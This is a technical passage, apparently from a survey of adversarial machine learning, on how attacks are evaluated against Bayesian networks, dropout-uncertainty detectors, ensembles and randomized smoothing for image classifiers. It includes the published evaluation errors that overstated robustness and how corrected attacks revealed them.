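The 2020 theorem is about the average of the loss gradients. Even when that average vanishes in a finite network, the gradient of the loss of the mean prediction may not, as the earlier comparison of the two targets showed.

Stating the theorem in terms of the loss raises another problem. Squared error and cross-entropy are never negative, so zero loss at an input is a minimum, where a smooth function has zero gradient. With squared error, the loss gradient therefore vanishes for each zero-loss network separately, before any averaging. Cross-entropy only approaches zero, but its gradient also shrinks as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches one, unless the gradients of the scores grow fast enough to compensate.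 Ordinary networks behave the same way and are still easy to fool, so a vanishing loss gradient is poor evidence of robustness. The 2022 theorem avoids this problem because it concerns the gradient of the network's output.

Both theorems, however, describe the gradient only at points on the data surface. Suppose that at a distance $t$ from the surface, the averaged probability of the true class in a two-class problem is $0.95 - 20t^2$. At $t = 0$ the slope is zero, so FGSM has no gradient to use. At $t = 0.01$ the slope is $-0.4$, and beyond $t = 0.15$ the system misclassifies the input. PGD with a random starting point would begin off the surface and follow the slope toward lower probabilities. The theorems do not rule out such a case. In Bortolussi and colleagues' plots for their Gaussian process, the slope perpendicular to the line of data is zero on the line, but away from it depends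 strongly on the assumed noise.

Finally, only the mean of the perpendicular gradient vanishes. Its variance generally doesn't, as Bortolussi and colleagues state, so the theorem doesn't protect a system that predicts with one sampled network. An attacker can also take the gradient of a few sampled networks and test whether the resulting perturbation fools the average. Even if all its premises hold, the argument shows only that an attacker who starts at a data point finds no average gradient. This is gradient masking, and adversarial examples can still exist nearby.

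### The experiments and their correction

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) tested Bayesian networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. For each of 500 images, the attack averaged loss gradients over 250 sampled networks, and PGD took 15 steps. Some networks came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and others from variational inference, which replaces the true posterior distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. For comparison, a random attack moved every pixel up or down at random by $\varepsilon$. The table gives the reported accuracy under each attack.

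| Network | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 85.0% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, variational inference | 95.6% | 93.6% | 93.8% |
| FashionMNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| FashionMNIST, variational inference | 74.4% | 83.4% | 91.6% |

Random sign perturbations lowered accuracy more than PGD in three of the four rows. The paper presents this as evidence that vanishing gradients made the attacks ineffective. But the random perturbations were also within the budget, so robust accuracy in the first row was at most 85%, regardless of the accuracy under PGD. The stronger effect of random signs resembles the warning sign about random search. The one-step attack also lowered accuracy more than the iterative one in three rows, which is another of the five warning signs.

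When Bortolussi and colleagues ran a similar test in 2022 on networks with one hidden layer, PGD was stronger than FGSM throughout. On MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, PGD lowered accuracy from 91.4% to 86.4% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, from 97.4% to 50.8% for variational inference and from 98.4% to 33.4% for an ordinary network. Both Bayesian networks were more accurate than the ordinary one under attack, but the result for variational inference was far below the 93.8% in the earlier paper, which used a different architecture.

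They also tried ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients, and found the Bayesian networks more robust against it than ordinary ones. This is weaker evidence of real robustness than it seems, because ZOO estimates the gradient from differences between outputs, so a gradient that really is close to zero hinders it too.

Feng and colleagues examined the code behind these claims in 2024 and found three faults:

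- The attack averaged the loss gradients of the sampled networks instead of differentiating the loss of their averaged prediction.
- The networks produced scores so large that the softmax calculation exceeded the range of computer arithmetic, and the gradient came out as exactly zero for many images.
- The attack applied the softmax function twice. The network already produced probabilities, and the standard loss function treated them as scores.

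Numerical rounding can also produce the zero gradients that the theorem predicts. If the highest score exceeds the others by 120, their probabilities are about $10^{-52}$. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds them all to zero. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero, with or without Bayesian averaging. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network.

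The second softmax compresses the loss. If a network is certain of the right answer among ten classes, it outputs one 1 and nine 0s, which the second softmax turns into 0.23 and 0.085. The loss can then vary only between 1.46 for certainty in the right answer and 2.46 for certainty in a wrong one, whereas ordinary cross-entropy starts at 0 and has no upper limit. According to Feng and colleagues, this weakens the attack. It may weaken attacks that use only the signs of the gradient's components just slightly, because the second softmax changes the gradient's length more than its direction. Feng and colleagues corrected the faults together, so their results do not show how much each one contributed.

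The corrected attacks gave very different figures on MNIST:

| Network and attack | Reported | Re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, PGD | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

PGD is now much stronger than FGSM, as it should be, but the columns differ in more than the quality of the attack. The reported figures are for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 15 steps of PGD, whereas Feng and colleagues used 40 steps and, according to their appendix, $\varepsilon = 0.3$. That is the usual budget for MNIST, and ordinary undefended networks also fail almost completely there. The 2.2% therefore shows that the Bayesian network had no meaningful protection at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, but not how far the 97.0% at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ would have fallen under a correct attack.

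At smaller perturbation budgets, Feng and colleagues report results only for their own networks. Robust accuracy varied a good deal with the random seed and training settings, and Bayesian networks had no marked advantage over ordinary ones. Bortolussi and colleagues, by contrast, found Bayesian networks more robust at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Their attack still averaged the loss gradients, which may explain part of the disagreement.

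Feng and colleagues also trained new networks with several methods and attacked the loss of the mean prediction, using ten samples per step. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, randomness made no visible difference to the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. Robust accuracy was 4.2% with Monte Carlo dropout, 5.3% with variational inference and 4.7% for a deterministic network. All three classified 93% to 95% of the unaltered images correctly.

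However, these networks used a dropout rate of only 0.1. In the linear example, the gradient from a single pass at this rate has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the mean gradient, so the attacker had little noise to average out. The result is strong evidence against the idea that Monte Carlo dropout makes a network robust at every rate, but weaker evidence about rates of 0.5 or more. The evidence on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is also limited, because the method was computationally feasible only for a network of about 100,000 parameters. Feng and colleagues leave open how it affects larger networks.

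They accept the analysis in the infinite limit, including the theorem, but argue that it does not explain the robustness seen in the experiments.

Similar mistakes affected other work on Bayesian networks. The attack published with a 2021 method for regularizing such networks followed the gradient of a single sampled network, applied softmax twice and used a step size far larger than the budget. Correcting these faults lowered accuracy under PGD on MNIST from 11.4% to 4.2% at $\varepsilon = 0.16$. Feng and colleagues found both the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the code for another 2021 method, which trains Bayesian networks for certified robustness. These errors produced a robust accuracy of 40% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on FashionMNIST, while they would expect a correct attack to give about 6%.

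### What remains after adversarial training

The re-tested networks in the tables above had no adversarial training. Adv-BNN, a 2018 defence, combines adversarial training with a Bayesian network by training a distribution over weights on adversarial examples. As described earlier, Zimmermann removed its apparent lead on STL-10 by averaging the attack's gradients. He compared it with his own ordinary network, whose adversarial training he had adjusted until it was more robust than the original paper's baseline. The published advantage of Adv-BNN was therefore due to a weak baseline as well as a weak attack.

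He then trained a second Bayesian network on examples from the averaged attack. The table shows results for both Bayesian networks under the averaged attack and for the ordinary network under PGD.

| Network | Unaltered images | $\varepsilon = 0.035$ | $\varepsilon = 0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, adversarial training | 53.9% | 30.6% | 10.8% |
| Adv-BNN, trained with one draw per step | 59.9% | 30.3% | 8.6% |
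| Adv-BNN, trained with averaged gradients | 53.2% | 31.2% | 13.4% |

When both kinds of network are adversarially trained, the better Bayesian network is ahead by 0.6 points at the smaller budget and 2.6 at the larger. Zimmermann thought the choice of training settings might explain the difference. The true gap could be even smaller, because he did not attack the loss of the mean prediction. He tested only one small dataset because problems in the published code kept him from repeating the test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

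The first column suggests that randomness during training can raise accuracy on unaltered images as a side effect. Adv-BNN trained with single draws was six points more accurate on these images than the ordinary network, and the advantage disappeared when the training attack averaged its gradients. PNI had a similar effect in the experiments by Popovic and colleagues. On the ResNet-50 at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, it raised accuracy on unaltered images from 78.1% to 82.0% and lowered robust accuracy from 50.9% to 44.5%. Noise probably weakens the attack that generates the training examples, so the network gains accuracy and loses robustness, much as it would if it were trained with a smaller perturbation budget.

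Thermometer encoding is not random, but it is consistent with this explanation. Its designers trained a model with the encoding against their own weak attack, and the model kept 30% accuracy under a strong one. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, a model given the same kind of adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%.

Adversarial training may also remove much of the randomness that is supposed to help. Feng and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that Adv-BNN-style training can make the distribution over weights collapse towards a single solution, which would leave little more than an ordinary adversarially trained network. They add that such training is not strictly Bayesian inference, because it replaces the data with examples generated during training. The resulting distribution does not approximate the posterior for the original data, so the usual justification for using its spread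 to measure uncertainty no longer applies.

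## Using dropout uncertainty to detect adversarial inputs

An attack that changes a dropout network's answer may still be detectable, because the random passes may disagree more than usual. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector on this idea, assuming that adversarial perturbations push an image off the thin surface, or manifold, on which natural images lie. Training constrains the network's behaviour much less away from this surface than near it, so outputs should vary more across dropout masks for adversarial images than for natural ones.

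### The variance score

Write $p(x,\theta_s)$ for the vector of class probabilities in pass $s$ and $\bar{p}(x)$ for the average of these vectors over $S$ passes. The uncertainty score is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\|p(x,\theta_s)\|^2 - \|\bar{p}(x)\|^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the Euclidean length. This equals the variance of each class's probability across the passes, summed over the classes. The detector reports an input as adversarial if $U(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and accepts it otherwise. Feinman's group used 50 passes. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used 30, and found that the number hardly mattered above 20.

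For the five passes used earlier to illustrate Monte Carlo dropout (0.9, 0.6, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 for the true class), each of the two classes has a variance of 0.052, so $U(x)$ is 0.104. With $\tau = 0.02$, a value Carlini and Wagner used, the detector would reject this input even if nobody had altered it. A higher threshold avoids such false alarms but lets more attacks through.

The score measures disagreement between passes, so it is zero when every pass gives the same wrong answer. A probability vector has a length of at most 1, so $U(x)$ cannot exceed $1 - \|\bar{p}(x)\|^2$. If the averaged prediction gives any class a probability of 0.99, the score is at most $1 - 0.99^2 = 0.0199$. An attacker who makes the averaged prediction 99% certain of a wrong class therefore evades a detector with a threshold of 0.02.

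### Total and epistemic uncertainty

Other detectors use entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all classes are equally likely. The entropy of the averaged prediction has two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p(x,\theta_s))}_{\text{data}} + \underbrace{I(x)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The data part is the uncertainty within a typical pass, as when a scrawled digit could be a 1 or a 7. The epistemic part $I(x)$, also called the mutual information, measures how much the passes disagree and reflects what the network has not learned.

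| Passes in a two-class problem | Total | Data | Epistemic | $U(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 0.5 to each class | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Half are certain of one class, half of the other | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| All give 0.99 to the same class | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that a detector should use the epistemic part of the uncertainty, because total uncertainty also causes false alarms on ambiguous natural images. They showed that the variance score is the first term in a series expansion of $I(x)$. In the five-pass example, the variance score is 0.104 and $I(x)$ is 0.124.

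They also pointed out that epistemic uncertainty can't exceed total uncertainty, because the rest of the total, data uncertainty, is never negative. An attack that makes the averaged prediction confident therefore lowers both. Ordinary attacks tend to do this anyway because they raise the probability of a wrong class.

### The first results

Feinman and colleagues trained dropout networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They counted how often an attack raised the variance score above the original image's score. Their iterative attack repeats the FGSM step within a budget, much like PGD.

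| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 74.7% |
| Iterative, stopping at the first misclassification | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Iterative, continuing well past it | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| Saliency map attack, which changes selected pixels | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The second and third rows show the weakness. An attack that stops at the first misclassification leaves the image near the decision boundary, where a different dropout mask can easily change the predicted class. If the attack continues, the passes come to agree on the wrong class. On CIFAR-10, only 4% of the images from these longer attacks had a higher score than the originals.

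The detector's headline results don't show this because they combine the variance with a second score, which estimates how densely training images of the predicted class surround the input in the network's last hidden layer. The combined detector distinguished adversarial images from natural and noisy ones with an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. The density score made up for the variance's weakness on the longer iterative attack, which decreased the density score for 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images. None of the attacks was designed to evade either score.

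Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, tested total uncertainty on MNIST, using fully connected networks and averaging ten passes. Under FGSM, an ordinary network became confidently wrong, while the entropy of the dropout networks rose with the size of the perturbation. A second attack took up to 40 steps of 0.01 towards the class "0". The dropout networks were still fairly uncertain at the end, and when they became confident, the altered digit had begun to look like a zero. Li and Gal described these results as initial. FGSM is a poor test of a detector because it takes only one step, with no further steps to make the passes agree.

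### Attacking the detector

Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors, including this one. Instead of fixing a perturbation budget, their attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

The loss $\ell$ is a margin loss on the scores before the softmax. It stops falling once the score for class $t$ exceeds every other score by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ balances misclassification against distance.

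They first confirmed that the variance score caught 96% of FGSM and saliency map examples on MNIST, with fewer than 1% false alarms. They then ran their own attack without taking the detector into account. The detector caught 75% of the adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, much better than most of the other nine detectors did against an attacker unaware of them.

Their first adaptive attack added the detector to the classifier as an extra class, "adversarial", with the score

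$$z_{\text{adv}}(x) = (1 + U(x) - \tau)\,\max_i z_i(x)$$

This score exceeds all the others exactly when $U(x) > \tau$, provided the highest ordinary score is positive. An attack that makes $t$ the winning class of the combined model therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. The method had worked against other detectors, but the variance score still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

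Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the use of probabilities in $U(x)$. In a two-class problem, the derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to the difference between the scores is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the scores are equal but only about 0.00005 when they differ by 10. The gradient of $U(x)$ can therefore vary by a factor of thousands during one attack, so no single value of $c$ works throughout.

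The shape of $U(x)$ may also have hindered the attack. If a share $q$ of the passes assigns probability 1 to the wrong class and the rest assign probability 1 to the right one, $U(x) = 2q(1-q)$. This is 0.18 when $q$ is 0.1, rises to 0.5 when $q$ is 0.5, and returns to 0.18 when $q$ is 0.9. While most passes are still right, lowering $U(x)$ therefore pushes $q$ back toward 0, which undoes the attack.

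The second adaptive attack left $U(x)$ out. Carlini and Wagner drew $K$ dropout masks, treated the resulting thinned networks as fixed, and summed their margin losses:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_j(x')$$

If many sampled networks all classify the input as $t$, networks with new dropout masks probably will too, and the variance will be small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

The sum uses scores, so its gradient doesn't vanish when a network becomes confident in the right answer. It also avoids the main drawback of averaging cross-entropy losses, which is that most of the perturbation can go towards passes that are already wrong. A network that favours $t$ by the margin $\kappa$ contributes no gradient to the sum, so the attack concentrates on networks that haven't reached that margin. Averaging the predictions first would be less suitable, since the attacker needs nearly all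 the passes to agree, and the average can be wrong even when they don't.

### What evasion cost

Requiring the passes to agree made the attack harder. If each pass is completely certain of one class or the other, $U(x)$ falls below 0.02 only when about 99% of the passes choose the same class, whereas a majority is enough to change the averaged answer.

On MNIST, the mean $\ell_2$ distortion rose from 2.05 for the unprotected network to 3.68, close to the level at which people notice the change. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold to 1.1, but the changes remained imperceptible. Carlini and Wagner called 3.68 the largest distortion that any of the ten defences required, although they also reported 3.81 for the density detector on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the density detector was useless because 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than the originals.

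To test whether the attacker needed the defender's weights, they also trained two networks on different data and attacked one. On MNIST, 90% of the resulting examples also fooled the other network, and raising the distortion by another 15%, to 4.23, increased this to 98%. They considered the small increase in distortion a success for the defence, because attacking with full knowledge had become nearly as hard as attacking without the weights. Examples that fool a network under many dropout masks also tend to fool separately trained networks, and on CIFAR-10 such examples need about four times the usual distortion.

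For these reasons, Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that was not completely broken, and randomization the most promising direction for further work. Their result shows that the detector increases the size of the smallest successful perturbation, but not that it protects a network at the perturbation limits researchers normally use. An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, and one that changes every MNIST pixel by 0.3 has a length of 8.4. Both are well above the mean distortions of the successful attacks, though those attacks spread their changes unevenly and may exceed the $\ell_\infty$ limit on some pixels.

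### Later detectors and a faulty test

Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced uniform dropout with sampling probabilities chosen separately for each input to minimize the variance. This brings more clean images below the threshold, which reduces false alarms. It can also lower the variance of adversarial images, but the researchers expected a smaller effect there because the perturbation makes the network unstable. They supported this with experiments, not a proof. An attack that makes nearly all the passes agree would remove much of the instability that the method needs.

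Smith and Gal moved the test from small images to photographs of cats and dogs. They took a residual network trained on ImageNet, put dropout before a new final layer, and used 20 passes. The table gives the AUROC at $\varepsilon = 10$ on a pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack | Total uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| Iterative | 6.9% | 70.8% |
| Iterative with momentum | 5.3% | 66.1% |

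Under the iterative attacks, total uncertainty was nearly always lower for adversarial images than for the others. Smith and Gal suggested that this was because the dataset contains many ambiguous photographs. Another likely cause is that the attacks push the network towards a confident wrong answer. An operator could flag unusually confident images instead, but an attacker could then stop the attack earlier.

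Epistemic uncertainty did better than chance, though even the published figures are too low for a reliable detector. Smith and Gal did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence. They also found meaningless images that a dropout network classified with high confidence, and suggested combining several dropout networks to fix this.

In 2024, Feng and colleagues found three errors in the code for this test:

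- The batch normalization layers, which rescale a network's internal values, were in training mode and used statistics from the current batch. Clean, noisy and adversarial images went through in separate batches, so the statistics could reveal which group an image belonged to.
- The code clipped the noisy images to values between 0 and 1, although their pixels were on a scale of 0 to 255. This destroyed most of their content and gave them very low epistemic uncertainty.
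- The attack applied the softmax twice, as in the other Bayesian evaluations that the group examined.

The clipping error alone could explain the detector's apparent success. The noisy images counted as non-adversarial, so their low uncertainty made the detector look better. If they made up half of the non-adversarial images and always had lower uncertainty than the adversarial ones, an overall AUROC of 70.8% would imply an AUROC of only 41.6% for separating clean images from adversarial ones, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

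After the corrections, accuracy on the accepted images stayed flat or fell as the detector rejected more images, so the detector did no better than random rejection. Epistemic uncertainty had no advantage over total uncertainty. Feng and colleagues also saw the gradients shrink during a 40-step attack, so they built a stronger one. The new attack first targeted the network with dropout off, then spent 40 steps lowering the uncertainty with dropout on. Accuracy fell to 2%, and the attack also evaded the detector. The network's dropout rate was 0.5, so a very low rate does not explain the failure.

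### Accuracy first, then uncertainty

Feng and colleagues also attacked their own networks with a two-stage method called PGD+. The first 40 steps raise the loss of the mean prediction. The next 40 start from the resulting image and lower the total uncertainty, while staying within the budget around the original image.

The order matters because $U(x) = 2q(1-q)$ falls as the passes come to agree, whether they are right or wrong. Lowering the uncertainty at the start would make more passes right, but once most are wrong, it makes more of them wrong. In the group's experiments, PGD+ was stronger than 80 steps aimed at accuracy alone or at a weighted sum of the two goals.

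The test set was half clean and half adversarial. At each rejection rate from 0% to 99%, the system discarded the most uncertain inputs, and the group measured accuracy on the rest. The average of these accuracies is the selective accuracy. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every adversarial image wrongly, random rejection scores 50%. A perfect detector scores about 85%, and one that discards all the clean images first scores about 15%. (Feng and colleagues give 87.5% and 12.5%, which treat the accuracy curve as a straight line.)

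The results for Monte Carlo dropout were:

| Test images | MNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | FashionMNIST, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 99.99% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Half FGSM | 83.3% | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| Half PGD | 24.6% | 31.9% | 22.9% |
| Half PGD+ | 27.3% | 28.9% | 19.7% |

The detector looks almost perfect against FGSM on MNIST, much as it did in the early experiments. It does far worse than random rejection against PGD, even though PGD doesn't take the uncertainty into account. The second stage of PGD+ strengthens the attack on two datasets and slightly weakens it on MNIST. Most of the drop in detection therefore comes from continuing an ordinary attack past the decision boundary, as the longer iterative attack did on CIFAR-10 in 2017.

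The table does not directly re-test the 2017 detector, because these networks had a dropout rate of 0.1 instead of 0.5 and their detector used total uncertainty instead of the variance score. The 98% success of the summed margin losses is more relevant to the 2017 design.

Better approximations to Bayesian inference helped somewhat. Networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2% under PGD+ on MNIST and 41.3% on FashionMNIST. The MNIST score is above random rejection, despite the paper's general conclusion that all the methods failed. However, the classifier's accuracy under PGD was below 1% on MNIST, so an operator would have depended entirely on this weak detector.

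Feng and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by Tramèr that a detector can be converted into a robust classifier, although the conversion takes an impractical amount of computation. A claim of near-perfect detection therefore implies that a robust classifier exists, so it deserves as much scrutiny as a direct claim of robustness.

### Making the model reject good inputs

Uncertainty estimates also help operators recognise images of a kind absent from the training data, such as a photograph of a shoe sent to a digit classifier. Any label for such an image is wrong, so the attacker only has to make the network confident.

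Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images and used PGD to lower the uncertainty of only the unfamiliar ones. For Monte Carlo dropout, selective accuracy fell from 83.9% to 20.0% with MNIST as the familiar set and FashionMNIST as the unfamiliar one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, it fell from 77.5% to 15.3%, which is about the lowest score possible, because the system discarded nearly all the familiar images before any unfamiliar ones.

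It did so because the attacked images had become less uncertain than the good ones, which the system therefore rejected first. This happens when the operator rejects a set share of inputs, for example by sending the most uncertain 20% to a person. With a fixed threshold, the system would accept as many good images as before, because their scores would not change. The harm would come from the unfamiliar images that it now accepted.

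An attacker who can alter the good images can also make them fail a fixed threshold. Feng and colleagues describe a 2021 attack by Galil and El-Yaniv that raises the uncertainty of correctly classified images and lowers that of misclassified ones. It works on ordinary networks and Monte Carlo dropout, but the attacker must know each image's true class.

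## Attacking fixed ensembles: averaged scores and majority votes

Gradient attacks on fixed ensembles often fail, even though these ensembles have no noise for the attacker to average out. The causes depend on how the ensembles combine their members' outputs.

### Scores, probabilities and votes

An ensemble of $M$ networks $f_1, \dots, f_M$ computes

$$F(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{ens}(f_m(x))$$

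and picks the class with the highest value. The function $\text{ens}$ can leave the scores unchanged, turn them into probabilities with a softmax, or turn them into a vote, which is 1 for the member's preferred class and 0 for the rest. Yu, Gao and Xu (2022), in *MORA*, examined attacks on all three. The four ensemble defences they tested had reported their robustness for averaged probabilities.

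Suppose an ensemble of three members classifies inputs into two classes. The members' margins (the true class's score minus the wrong class's) are 10, 10 and 0.5, and the gradients of these margins all have the same length.

| Rule | Output | Share of the gradient from member 3 | The answer changes when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged scores | Mean margin of 6.83 | 33% | The margins add up to less than 0 |
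| Averaged probabilities | 0.87 for the true class | 99.96% | The three probabilities add up to less than 1.5 |
| Majority vote | 3 to 0 | There is no gradient | Two members change their votes |

The second row shows the effect of saturation. The derivative $p(1-p)$ of a member's probability is 0.235 for member 3 but only 0.000045 for the other two, so the gradient of the averaged probability comes almost entirely from member 3. Even if an attack drives that member's probability to zero, the average is still 0.67 and the ensemble is right. By then member 3 is also saturated, so the gradient is tiny. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so it can continue unless rounding has turned the gradient into zero, but it has already used many steps on a member that could not change the answer alone.

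Averaging scores avoids saturation, but if the attack pushes member 3's margin below −20, that member outweighs the other two. Yu and colleagues fooled ensembles that average scores while most members still classified the input correctly.

An attacker can compute a perturbation using a different rule from the one the ensemble uses to combine its members, for example by following the gradient of the averaged scores when the ensemble averages probabilities. The attack in *MORA* gives each member its own weight and recalculates it during the attack, based on how easily that member can be used to change the ensemble's output.

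### Members that pull in different directions

Gradients can also cancel between members. For example, suppose three linear members classify a two-dimensional input. Each has a margin of 1, which falls by 1 per unit of distance in that member's worst direction, and the three directions are 120° apart. A step of length 1 in member 1's worst direction brings that member to its boundary but raises the other two margins by 0.5 each. The three gradients add up to zero, so none of the rules gives the attacker a direction at the original input.

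With averaged scores, this ensemble is completely robust, because the margins add up to 3 at every input. It is vulnerable under majority voting and averaged probabilities. If the attacker moves the input directly opposite to member 1's worst direction, member 1's margin rises and the other two margins fall at half that rate. Beyond a distance of 2, both are negative and the wrong class wins the vote by two to one. Beyond about 4.2, the averaged probability of the true class also falls below one half, because member 1's probability cannot rise above 1 to compensate. The gradient at the original input can therefore be zero whether or not the ensemble is robust.

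Starting from a random point moves the attack away from the point where the gradients cancel exactly. Gradients in real ensembles rarely cancel exactly, but Yu and colleagues argue that training members to have different gradients makes the average gradient small or inaccurate, so attackers overestimate the ensemble's robustness.

### Replacing a vote with a smooth function

A vote count has a derivative of zero except where it jumps, so an attacker needs to compute gradients on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate, and uses the real vote only to check whether the attack worked.

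Yu and colleagues soften each vote by dividing the scores by a temperature $\tau$ before the softmax, with $\tau = 0.1$:

$$\text{ens}(f_m(x)) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{f_m(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, this becomes the vote itself. The temperature decides which members still have a gradient:

| $\tau$ | Softened vote at a margin of 0.5 | Derivative at a margin of 0.5 | Derivative at a margin of 10 |
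|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.066 | Effectively 0 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.235 | 0.000045 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

With a low temperature, the surrogate approximates the vote closely but removes the gradient of every confident member. Raising the temperature restores these gradients but makes the surrogate behave more like an average of scores. An attacker can start with a high temperature and lower it as the members approach their decision boundaries.

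Carlini and Wagner summed capped margin losses over dropout masks. These losses also suit attacks on a majority vote, because they focus the attack on members that still vote for the right class.

### A vote with a proven guarantee

Randomized smoothing collects its votes from one network, the base classifier $f$, applied to many noisy copies of the input. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter defined the smoothed classifier as

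$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\eta) = c\right), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

This definition uses exact probabilities, as if the number of votes were unlimited, so $g$ is a fixed function of $x$. A real system can only estimate $g(x)$ by sampling.

Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length below

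$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

changes the answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a vote of 90% to 10%, the certified radius $R$ is 0.64. If the vote is 60% to 40%, it is only 0.13.

The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around $x$ and one around $x + \delta$. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap heavily, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most votes. It has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$, and after the shift it still gives the original class a share of

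$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

In the example with 90% of the votes, a perturbation of length 0.3 reduces the share to 75% at worst, and one of length 0.64 reduces it to 50% at worst. The bound is tight because some base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ would fail just beyond $R$, so nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

The guarantee comes from the margin of the vote and the overlap of the noise, not from gradients, so it holds against any attacker and for any base classifier, differentiable or not. A majority vote among five separately trained networks also has zero gradient, but it has no comparable guarantee, because one small perturbation could change all five votes.

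The guarantee reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. Raising the noise level $\sigma$ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, with $\sigma = 0.25$, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images and certifiably right within a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With $\sigma = 1$, it was certifiably right within a radius of 3 on 12% of images, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. A perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 1 can change 1,000 pixel values by 8 each on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

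To certify an image, Cohen and colleagues ran 100 passes to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet image in 2019. They accepted a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, this procedure can certify a radius of only about $3.8\sigma$. An ordinary prediction needed only 100 passes and 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the system abstain with a perturbation shorter than $R$, which cannot change the winner but can bring the vote close to a tie.

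The smoothed classifier's robustness lies between the lower bound given by the certificate and the upper bound given by attacks. Salman and colleagues attacked this classifier using the loss of the averaged softmax output as a surrogate for the vote. With one noisy copy of the input per step, the attack was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base network without noise. It grew stronger as the number of copies increased to about 128, narrowing the gap between the accuracy under attack and the certified accuracy.

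Salman and colleagues then trained base networks on the adversarial examples that this attack produced. Certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% on ImageNet at a radius of 127/255, and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. Although a weak attack in ordinary adversarial training can make the resulting network look more robust than it is, it cannot inflate certified accuracy here, because the certification procedure uses only the finished network's votes.

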